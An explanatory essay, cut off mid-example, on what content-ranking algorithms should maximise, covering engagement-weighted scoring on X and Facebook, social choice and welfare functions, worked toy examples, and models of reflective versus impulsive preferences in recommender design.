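# What should a content-ranking algorithm maximise? Social choice and welfare criteria for recommender systems

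## What a ranking objective is, and where collective choice enters

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person out of a very large number. Facebook's feed and YouTube's home page are examples, and many comment sections use a simple recommender to order comments. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender, unlike a search engine, often has no query to work from. The company that runs it therefore has to supply some standard for what comes first. That standard is the ranking objective, the quantity the algorithm maximises when it selects and orders what a user will see.

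On large social media platforms, the ranking objective consists mostly of predicted engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, but they all face the same difficulty as engagement. Users want different things, and a screen has room for only a few items. Social choice theory studies such problems in general. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective outputs.

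### From a thousand posts to a ranked feed

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy compared Facebook, X, TikTok, YouTube and Reddit for the Knight First Amendment Institute and found that all five build a feed in the same three stages. The platform selects a pool of candidate posts, ranks them by a score, and then assembles the feed from the top candidates, advertisements and anything else the company wants to insert.

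*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, by three Meta managers, Lada, Wang and Yan, describes how Facebook ranked posts in 2021. Each user had more than a thousand candidate posts, mostly shared by friends, groups and pages since the user's last visit. After checks for problem content, a lightweight model cut the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks then predicted how likely the user was to like each remaining post, comment on it and so on. The system combined those predictions into one score per post and sorted the posts by score. A final pass adjusted the order for variety, so that users didn't see several videos in a row.

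Most of what people argue about sits in the combining step. X (2026) has published its version. A model predicts the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking the post, replying, reposting, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score of a post for a user = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + w₁₅ × P(action 15)

Liking and sharing have positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, which push a post down.

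Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two posts. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, pointed to a file in an earlier release of the platform's code that, taken at face value, made a reply worth 27 retweets and a like worth half a retweet. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like from some user and a 0.1% chance of a reply, while a provocative remark about immigration has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Under those weights the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.077, and the remark scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.28, so the remark ranks higher. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the photograph would score more than three times as high as the remark.

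The predictions in this sum are matters of fact, and a company can check them against what users go on to do. But no amount of click data could show that a reply is worth 54 likes. Somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice makes the score an objective.

The score is only a proxy for the company's aim. Facebook's managers describe their aim as long-term value for users. YouTube has aimed at "valued watchtime", which combines how long a person will watch with how much they will value it. Both are hard to observe, and the Knight First Amendment Institute comparison describes likes, comments and session length as proxies for such aims. Revenue, chiefly from advertising, underlies the stated aims. An argument about the ranking objective can therefore be about the aim or about whether the proxy tracks it, and the proxy often diverges from the aim.

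### Twelve users and three slots

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of comment ranking simple enough to work through by hand. The model has n users, a stock of posts, and a list with k slots that everybody sees. Each user either approves of a post or does not; in practice, an upvote or a like would stand in for approval. The approval profile records which users approve of which posts. It leaves out a lot, including how much each user likes a post, since somebody who loves it and somebody who finds it passable each give it one approval.

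A social choice function takes everyone's preferences and returns a collective decision, here a set of k posts or a ranking of them. Choosing k posts has the same form as electing a committee of k members. *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections* (2023) likewise defines a committee rule as a function that takes an approval profile and a size k and returns the winning committees.

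A social welfare function combines individuals' utilities into one number so that outcomes can be compared. The utilitarian version adds the utilities up. An egalitarian version uses the utility of the worst-off person. Picking the outcome with the highest number turns a social welfare function into a social choice function.

Now suppose twelve users share a list with three slots. Seven belong to group L and five to group R. Everyone in L approves of posts a, b and c, everyone in R approves of posts d and e, and three users from each group approve of post f.

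| Post | Approvals from L (7 users) | Approvals from R (5 users) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| b | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| c | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| d | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| e | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| f | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Ranking the posts by number of approvals gives the three slots to a, b and c, which have 21 approvals in total. The next-best sets of three, such as a, b and f, have 20. Every member of L approves of all three chosen posts, but no member of R approves of any, although R makes up five twelfths of the audience.

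In the literature on elections this is the utilitarian rule. Revel and colleagues call it the engagement rule, since approvals on a real platform would mostly be likes and upvotes. Its defenders can fairly say that it uses no group labels and gives every approval the same weight. R still loses out because the rule scores each post separately. Once a is on the list, every member of L has a post they like, but b and c still get their full seven points each. X's ranking model also scores each post without regard to the others in the batch, although a later step lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author.

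Let a user's utility be the number of posts on the list that they approve of. The list a, b, c has a total utility of 21 and a minimum of 0. Swapping c for d lowers the total to 19 but raises the minimum to 1, because each member of R then has one approved post. A utilitarian would keep c and an egalitarian would make the swap, and the approval profile alone does not determine which choice is right.

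An objective is fair if it distributes benefit or visibility among users or creators by a stated principle, so its fairness depends on the principle chosen. Counting approvals is fair if each approval should earn a point, but unfair if five users in twelve are owed a slot. An objective is benign if pursuing it neither leaves users worse off by their own reflective judgement nor harms third parties. An objective can meet either criterion and fail the other. If a, b and c are harmless posts about gardening, the list may be benign and still give R nothing. A list that divides its slots fairly between the groups is not benign if both groups will regret having read the posts.

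### Does a personalised feed involve any collective choice?

All this assumes that everyone sees the same list, as in a comment section. Most feeds are personal, so a natural objection is that the difficulty disappears. If group L sees a, b and c while group R sees d, e and f, the number of approvals rises from 21 to 34 and neither group has to compromise.

The objection is correct under certain conditions, which Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) describe in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*. If the system knows exactly how much each user would enjoy each item, tastes never change, and the stock of items is given, then the best policy is to show each user the item they would enjoy most, and the choice for one user does not affect the choice for another. The authors, who work at Google, think that these conditions fail in practice.

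In X's published formula, each weight depends on the action but is the same for every user. Lada and colleagues do speak of defining "an objective function for Juan", their imaginary Facebook user, and his ranking is partly personal. If Juan hardly ever comments, his predicted probability of commenting is close to zero, so comments play almost no part in his ranking. But that personalises the predictions, not how much a comment counts relative to a like. Facebook looked for guidance on the relative weights in surveys that asked people which interactions they found meaningful and which posts were worth their time. According to Stray and colleagues, platforms typically put such questions to a very small fraction of their users and commonly train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

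Using a shared weight also assumes that the same behaviour means the same thing for everyone. If older people read more slowly than younger people, a score that counts reading time will overstate older people's satisfaction. This is a mistaken interpersonal comparison, even though every user has a separate feed.

The predictions also draw on other people. A recommender learns that those who liked one thing tend to like another, so upvotes and viewing times from many users shape each user's ranking. Stray and colleagues count this as a mechanical form of preference aggregation. That may be a little generous, since using my habits as evidence about your tastes is not the same as giving me a vote on your feed. Still, a small or less active group supplies less training data, and the system may serve its members worse as a result. Broadly appealing content gathers more signals of every kind, which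 tilts some systems towards it even if nobody intended that. In the example, a model that learns from seven members of L and five of R will tend to predict L's preferences better.

A platform could in principle avoid these problems by giving each user their own weights and collecting enough data on everyone, but creators would still compete for exposure. Exposure is the share of user attention that an item or creator receives from its positions in rankings, and it is limited. In the example, twelve users with three slots each make 36 places. The personalised version gives a, b and c seven places each and d, e and f five each. Any further place for d has to come from some other post, however much data the platform has on its users. Platforms sometimes intervene in this competition directly. TikTok, for example, has used its ranking algorithm to make sure that selected creators reach a minimum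 number of views, so that they keep posting.

A ranking affects users partly through its effect on which creators stay. Boutilier and colleagues give an example with eight users and two creators. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who reaches fewer than four users in a period leaves. If the system gives everyone their favourite, the second creator reaches only three users and leaves, and those three have to make do with the first creator's work from then on. If the system instead sends the second creator one of the five, a user who hardly minds which creator they see, each creator has four users and both stay. Three users keep what they like, while the user who moved and the first creator each lose a little. The best feed to give that user therefore depends on what three other users enjoy, and somebody has to judge whether the benefit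 to those three justifies the losses.

The case is a toy with many acknowledged unrealistic assumptions, and the size of the effect in practice is less clear. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) takes up a similar worry, that creators who chase exposure will all make sports videos because most users like sports, leaving users with rarer tastes unserved. Its fairly reassuring main theorem is that the best attainable welfare is at most 1 + O(1/log K) times welfare at the worst equilibrium, where K is the number of items each user sees, so the bound on the loss shrinks as the lists grow longer. The proof requires some randomness in what users choose. It also requires that creators compete for engagement rather than exposure, and the platform partly controls what they compete for.

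Users also affect one another more directly. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute comparison, Facebook's ranking has taken into account the engagement a post might produce if the user reshares it, so a post can rise in Juan's feed because of what his friends would do with it. Some effects also reach people outside the feed. Boutilier and colleagues contrast two groups who each read only about their own hobby with two groups who each read only their own side's account of an important news event. Every user might be equally content in both cases, but the second could damage public debate in ways that would not show up in either group's satisfaction.

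Personalisation therefore reduces the conflict, sometimes greatly, but does not remove it. A company that has never written down a social welfare function still decides how much one user's or creator's gain counts against another's loss. Boutilier and colleagues recommend writing the function down because designers then have to state the trade-offs they are making. They add that the formalism gives no guidance on which trade-offs are right, and that the impossibility theorems of Kenneth Arrow and others show that it cannot.

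### The interest from AI alignment

Some of the people who took up these questions came from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that feeds pursue metrics only weakly correlated with what users care about. They thought correcting this would be good practice for aligning far more capable systems, because recommenders already receive feedback from billions of people and face constant attempts at manipulation. They guessed that success would solve 1 to 10% of the larger problem, but said they had very low confidence in their figures. In 2021 they conceded that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was weak, though they thought their main argument still held.

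Vendrov and Nixon focused mostly on serving each user better. Andrew Critch, in a 2020 survey of ten AI research areas, thought that aligning one system with one person left the larger problem open. He scored each area on how much it would help prevent risks on the scale of human extinction. He gave preference learning 1 out of 10 and computational social choice, which uses algorithms to model and carry out group decisions, 7, though he called the scores entirely subjective. He expected companies to sell individually aligned systems widely, and those systems to interact too quickly for people to supervise. He thought society would therefore need an "algorithmic social contract", a set of broadly agreeable principles for algorithms to obey, and that computational social choice was the most mature field for working one out. He credited the idea of the contract to Iyad Rahwan and considered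 existing methods far from adequate for it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes a similar view of language models, treating the pipelines that align them as systems for aggregating preferences.

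## The case for engagement as the measure of value

Companies rank by engagement partly because they can record it in bulk, but the practice also has a principled defence. Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If Juan reads an article he could have scrolled past, that is some evidence that he preferred to read it. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, several of whom worked on policy at Instagram, call the choice to engage a strong indication that people get genuine value from content (*Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). They add that news organisations judge their own work by views and clicks.

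There is also a moral argument for engagement. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that "hard-headed engineers" at the platforms often regard any separate judgement of quality as paternalistic. In their view, a company that overrides people's clicks is substituting its own taste for theirs.

Asking people what they want, the obvious alternative to measuring engagement, works less well than one might hope. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms. One platform said that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. People nearly always answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Their answers also change with the wording, and companies sometimes choose the wording that best supports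 a decision they already want to make. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use the controls that adjust a feed, and some of them do so strategically, for example by reporting posts they don't want other people to see. Clicks can be manipulated too, but there are vastly more of them.

The case for engagement is stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* distinguishes deliberate action from behaviour such as pausing over a post, because ranking by pauses amplifies "trashy content that people can't help rubbernecking". A defender of engagement can accept this and give more weight to replies and shares than to pauses.

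### Does personalisation help people find things?

Before Instagram ranked its feed, people missed 70% of the posts in it, including almost half of those from close connections, according to Arcamona and colleagues. This shows that the feed needed some form of ranking, though not necessarily the one Instagram chose. A study at Netflix gives a better idea of what personalisation itself adds.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) uses the viewing records of about two million American Netflix subscribers over 35 days in early 2025. Its model treats each day as a choice between watching one of roughly 7,000 titles and watching nothing. A title's appeal to a user is the sum of its fit with their viewing history, a bonus if it is prominent on the home page, and a random term. The main difficulty is that Netflix recommends titles to people who might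 well have watched them anyway. To separate the effect of taste from that of recommendation, the researchers used the random variation that the system introduces in order to learn. They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less. The predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

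The researchers used the model to simulate replacing the current system with simpler ones. They measured engagement as the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration as the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing.

| Replacement system | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
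| Matrix factorisation, Netflix's approach about ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |

Personalisation on Netflix gets more people watching and spreads their viewing over more titles than a popularity chart would. A user who gets a recommendation is also much more likely to watch the title than an average user who does not. The researchers attribute 51% of this gap to the first user's existing interest, 7% to the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 42% to Netflix picking users who respond unusually strongly to the recommendation. Moderately popular titles gain most from this targeting. Recommendations therefore seem to work much more by matching people with suitable titles than by general promotion.

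Five of the six authors worked at Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor, but they decline to make precise claims about what users gain. They think higher retention should reflect greater welfare. But their model uses a single bonus for all the effects of a recommendation, whether people learn from it that a title exists or that they would like it, and these effects have different implications for welfare. Their caution seems right because, if the bonus counted as welfare, moving any title to the top of the page would make viewers better off by definition.

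### From predicted actions to total welfare

With pⱼ(u, i) for the predicted probability of action j and wⱼ for its weight, the score of post i for user u is

s(u, i) = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(u, i)

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists some of the weights in X's code in August 2026: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 4 for a follow, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. With the same invented probabilities as before, the holiday photograph scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.001 = 0.055, and the provocative remark scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.060. The remark still ranks higher, but by far less than under the 2023 weights. A 0.1% chance that the user copies the photograph's link to send to a relative would add 0.02 to its score and put it ahead.

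Now suppose that each action is worth a fixed amount to the user who takes it, that the weight equals this amount, and that a post which prompts no action is worth nothing. The score is then the utility that user u can expect from post i. Adding up the scores of the posts in each user's feed F(u), and then adding across users, gives

W = Σᵤ Σ_{i in F(u)} s(u, i)

This is a utilitarian social welfare function. Each term concerns one user and one post, so W is largest when every user gets their own highest-scoring posts. On this reading, a company that sorts each feed by predicted engagement maximises total utility.

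Ranking one person's feed depends only on the ratios between the weights and doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. A company does make that comparison when it tests a new version of its algorithm by adding up everyone's actions. Under X's weights, a change that leads one user to write three more replies and twenty others to give one fewer like each gains 15 points and loses 10. As Cunningham and colleagues observe, a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement, so those users dominate such totals.

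X's actual weights are hard to interpret as utilities. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's account of the August code, they also compensate for how rare an action is. But an expected-utility calculation already accounts for rarity through the action's probability, so a weight raised for that reason measures something other than value. The weights also change quickly. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of a later release, Mick puts a like at 0.708 and copying a link still at 20. Copying a link therefore went from being weighted 40 times as heavily as a like to about 28 times within months, and users' feelings about links probably had not changed that fast.

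### How companies choose the weights

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reports that employees set the weights using A/B tests (which compare randomly assigned groups of users), surveys and their own judgement. They rely heavily on judgement because finding the best weights for long-term retention would take many large, long experiments. They therefore use rules of thumb, such as valuing a long comment more than a short one. YouTube acted on a similar idea in 2012, when it stopped maximising clicks alone and added watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

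Milli, Pierson and Garg work out what the weights should be in a simple model, where two producers compete for the top place in one user's feed and the user wants the better item to come first. An action is value-faithful to the extent that the user is likelier to take it on the better item. It is noisy if predictions of it vary a lot with the training data. Up to a common scale, the best weight for the user is

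wⱼ = (value-faithfulness of action j) / (variance of its prediction)

If a share is twice as value-faithful as a like, but its prediction has eight times the variance, the share should get a quarter of the like's weight. In this model, how easily producers can manipulate an action affects their own welfare but not the user's, because both producers put in the same effort and the effects cancel out.

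A test of the rule used a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook, ranking widely viewed links from 2017. It took the "love" reaction as the benchmark of value and valued other reactions by their correlation with it. The resulting weights performed better than Facebook's own, which counted every emoji reaction five times as much as a like. This is partly because the same benchmark was used to set the weights and to judge them. The stronger evidence is that the links they favoured also contained less misinformation and came from better sites, though the rule did not aim for either. Still, a love reaction is itself a form of engagement, and the rule needs an initial measure of value that behaviour alone cannot supply.

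The choice of weights can have large effects. In 2018 Facebook changed its weights as part of a move to a metric called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour exchanges between people over passive reading. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the change was helping divisive content spread and so encouraging publishers to make it. According to a leaked Facebook document, European political parties felt the change had forced them into more negative messages and more extreme positions.

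Facebook's tests on users found much smaller effects. In one, the new metric raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. The complaints came from those with a stake in the ranking, but they concerned what publishers and political parties produced. Both groups of users were reading the same publishers, so comparing them would largely miss a change in what those publishers wrote, and the results therefore do not refute the complaints. In 2021 Facebook stopped giving political posts any credit for predicted comments or shares.

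### Engagement as a means to retention

Cunningham says that executives care most about long-run retention, usually measured by the number of people who use the service each day, and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Revealed preference is a more convincing argument for retention than for clicks, because people click on a misleading headline before they know what the article is like, but have learned this by the time they return after a month of such headlines. A daily count of users also spreads influence more evenly, since each person adds at most one to it, however many replies they write.

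Ranking by engagement raises retention. Cunningham puts the usual gain in daily users over a chronological feed at 1 to 9%, although the ranked feeds in such experiments also use many other signals. Adding measures of quality can raise retention further. When Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered within three months.

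Cunningham's model explains why. Let r be a post's effect on retention, e its predicted engagement and q its predicted quality, all scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If they are jointly normal, the best estimate of r is

E[r | e, q] = [(ρₑ − γρ_q)e + (ρ_q − γρₑ)q] / (1 − γ²)

where ρₑ and ρ_q are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and γ is their correlation with each other. Suppose ρₑ is 0.3, γ is −0.2, and quality on its own has no correlation with retention at all. Engagement then gets a weight of 0.3/0.96, or about 0.31, and quality gets 0.06/0.96, or about 0.06. Quality earns a positive weight because, of two equally engaging posts, the better one does more to bring people back. A company that cared only about retention would still have a reason to rank by quality.

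There is less evidence on surveys. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used survey answers about individual posts. Several had found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive".

Companies that want to retain users have a reason to demote posts that disappoint them, but not posts that users enjoy but that harm others. Abuse and hyper-partisan politics are often both engaging and good for retention, according to Cunningham, and users often say they like such material. Platforms demote it anyway, out of conscience or because advertisers and regulators object, even though people then use the platforms less.

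### What the position has to assume

For feeds sorted by weighted engagement to maximise total welfare, the following would have to be true:

1. People are better off for taking the actions that have positive weights, in proportion to those weights.
2. Posts that prompt no recorded action have no value to the user, or their value does not affect which posts should come first.
3. The value of a post does not depend on what else is in the feed.
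4. An action is worth the same to everyone, wherever users share a list or the company adds up results across users.
5. What one user sees does not help or harm anybody else.
6. Users' tastes, the supply of posts and the meaning of each action stay the same whatever the company ranks by.

Defenders need these assumptions to hold only roughly, since small errors unrelated to a post's score will rarely change the order much. Systematic errors are more serious. For example, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts that users said made them feel worse.

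Optimising for retention relaxes the first assumption, because people can regret many individual clicks and still be right to come back. But it assumes that they come back because the service is good for them, not out of habit or because their friends are there. It also gives the most influence to people who might leave. If someone will open the app tomorrow whatever it shows them, their dislike of the content doesn't affect the metric.

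## The case for what users would endorse on reflection

Clicks and return visits record what people do, and people often do things they would rather not. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this by letting people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Participants had no incentive to set limits, yet 78% set ones strict enough to restrict their use and kept them into the final weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

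An objective based on reflective utility would rank content by the value a person would assign to it after thinking about it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites the screen-time experiment and explains why behaviour is a poor guide to that value. Brown starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. Suppose someone stops scrolling for twelve seconds while a flashy video plays. They may enjoy such videos, think them a waste of time, or hate this one and watch it anyway. They may have stopped only because their spouse was talking to them. The platform records twelve seconds in every case, and more data on viewing time would not distinguish them.

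*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences more exactly, as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Behaviour reveals these preferences only when people already have all three.

### How a longer session can be a worse one

A company that only wants to make its users happy can still misjudge what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare it to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes by how much the guest eats will refill the bowl in both cases.

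Their model divides the user into an impulsive system 1 and a deliberate system 2, and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The user scrolls through items one at a time. Four quantities determine how the visit goes:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
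- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net gain of v̄ − W. Once system 2 has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding the phases together gives

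expected session length: T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility: S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit. If S would be negative, the user stays away, and both quantities are zero.

When p is 0, the second term disappears from each line, and S equals (v̄ − W) × T. If a company then lengthens sessions by raising q, utility rises in exact proportion, so maximising engagement is a sound policy. Once p is above 0, the same gain in engagement can mean opposite things. Take v̄ = 2 and W = 1:

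| Content | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Appeals more to system 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Appeals still more to system 1 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow from five items to eight in both the second and third rows. Users get 60% more out of a visit in the second row and 60% less in the third. A company that tests new versions of its feed by session length would count both as equally successful.

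The last two rows show the sudden quitting that the model predicts. As p rises, sessions lengthen steadily until a visit is worth nothing to the user, who stops coming if p rises any further. If the company can change only p, the value that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

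This weakens the argument for retention. System 2 decides whether to come back, so return visits carry some information about reflective utility. But the user in the table comes back whether a visit is worth 5 or 0.1. Across many users with different alternatives, the number of visitors would fall more gradually, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching it alongside session length. The prediction also assumes that users estimate correctly what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who always expects to stay five minutes and always stays an hour could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off.

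### Chips, salad and the content manifold

A company can set p, q and v̄ only indirectly, by choosing features it can observe, such as topic, length and format. Each choice produces some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of attainable combinations the content manifold. Whether engagement is a good objective depends on the shape of this set.

Gripping content is often more enjoyable too. The table leaves this out because it raises p with everything else fixed, which makes any appeal to system 1 look bad. Suppose instead that v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8 and W at 1. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 now raises both session length and utility from 5 to 6. Above p = 0.5, utility falls while sessions keep lengthening, up to a maximum of about 13.6 items, where utility is again zero. A company that banned everything gripping would serve its users badly, though less badly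 than one that maximised engagement.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content on a manifold differs from the best content, it must either tempt users more to continue on impulse (a higher p), or keep offering value for longer but less of it per item (a higher q and a lower v̄). The second case can occur without any lapse of self-control. If p is 0 and each video takes time worth 1 to the user, watching an average of ten instructional videos worth 1.3 each gives a net utility of 3, whereas watching an average of five worth 2 each gives 5. The longer series is more engaging because users need more videos to learn what they came to find out.

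They also show when engagement is safe. If p never exceeds some number α, and v̄ always stays within β of a typical value v₀, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

2βT* + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T* is the session length under the best content. The loss shrinks to nothing as α and β approach zero. Content of this kind resembles salad, which a host can safely refill. The theory alone can't settle which platforms serve salad and which serve chips, but it does suggest something to ask users. If people say they wanted to see five items and they saw eight, the excess of three equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.75. Minimising the excess would still be a poor objective, because people who never visit have no excess at all.

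The same distinction matters for features meant to help people stop. In the model, mixing two kinds of content averages their values of p, q and v̄. Suppose one item in ten becomes a reminder to take a break, which has no value, doesn't appeal to system 1 and can't satisfy anyone. For the users in the table with p = 0.75, session length falls from 8 to about 7.6 and utility rises from 2 to about 2.4. For those with p = 0, utility falls from 5 to about 4.4, since the reminders interrupt people who had no trouble stopping.

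### Why recommending only worthy things fails

The user in this model decides only whether to carry on. People on YouTube or Netflix also choose among titles, and Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model that choice. For a given user, each item has an enrichment u, the value they get from consuming it, and a temptation v, its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

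choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. The options include the recommended items and one outside option, something the user could do instead of using the platform.

The obvious way to serve reflective utility is to recommend the most enriching items, but people may not choose them. One of the three researchers made *Lawrence of Arabia* their first order from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it four months later, unwatched. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the enrichment of what people consume rather than of what the platform recommends:

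maximise E[Σₜ u(i*(t))]

where i*(t) is whatever the user ends up choosing in round t, on the platform or off it.

Their own examples show how much this depends on the alternatives. The numbers here are invented, with λ at 0.25:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| *MythBusters*, a popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
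| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling (outside option) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Revising for an exam (outside option) | 10 | 2 | 4 |

A user who would otherwise gamble still does so if the platform recommends only the lecture, for an enrichment of 1. If it recommends *MythBusters*, they watch it and get 6. If it then adds the cat video to the list, they choose that instead and get 2. An extra recommendation can therefore do any amount of harm here, whereas in standard models it can't hurt because the user is free to ignore it.

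If a student would otherwise be revising, the best recommendation is the lecture, because the student will turn it down and go back to work. Recommending nothing would work equally well.

When the platform doesn't know which alternative a user has, it should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting what the user gets if they turn it down. If gambling and revision are equally likely, *MythBusters* gives 6 and the lecture gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5. The lecture is better once the chance of revision exceeds five in nine.

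Anwar and colleagues prove that applying this rule afresh in each round is optimal over any number of rounds, a property they call "locally greedy". Since the user takes whichever item has the highest choice score, recommending a set is equivalent to recommending only its top scorer. If a strategy delays the best item, the platform can move that item forward without losing any expected enrichment, and repeating this produces the greedy order. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything about the user except which outside option they will have, so it does not address the harder problem of estimating enrichment from ratings and clicks.

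In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the greedy rule outperformed four simpler ones. More surprisingly, when the platform's items were more enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or by temptation alone served users better than ranking by ratings or by enrichment alone, because it kept users away from those alternatives.

The researchers then used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. It has no record of which films the site recommended or which ones people passed over, so they reconstructed plausible choices from the times of the ratings. They assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, counted films outside their sample as outside options, and estimated how tempting each film was. They then treated these estimates as the truth and simulated 50 rounds of viewing. Their rule again beat ranking by ratings and ranking by clicks. This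 is limited evidence, because no real viewers received recommendations and the simulated ones followed the model for which the rule is provably the best. If the model is right, the test does suggest that the gap between worthy and tempting films in ordinary ratings is large enough to affect the result.

Anwar and colleagues limit their claim to platforms where people choose what to consume, such as YouTube and Netflix. On X, Bluesky, Instagram or Facebook, people take in each post almost as soon as it appears, so a worthy post rarely goes unseen the way *Lawrence of Arabia* went unwatched. The more pressing problem on those platforms is when the user manages to stop, which the two-systems model addresses.

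The idea that the best recommendation may be none at all matters more when a bad one does more harm. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply it to outings, where someone who drives across town to a disappointing restaurant can't get the time back. In their simulated city, where the travellers were also artificial, a standard recommender left 39.7% of people worse off than their own choice would have. A version that withheld any suggestion with a high expected regret reduced this to 31.3% and raised the average net utility of a trip from 0.089 to 0.242.

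### Can users train the algorithm themselves?

The company may not need to change its objective. If the algorithm learns from behaviour, people who regret a kind of content can stop opening it, and their feeds should improve. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead a user has to look for this to be worth the effort.

In one of Shirali's examples, a person opens a music service at work wanting calm music, but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. System 2 determines whether the person accepts what the service offers, and system 1 determines how long they listen. The algorithm maximises listening time and infers each user's type from what they accept. Everyone listens to the singer for longer. Suppose enough other users really want the singer for the algorithm to offer those songs by default.

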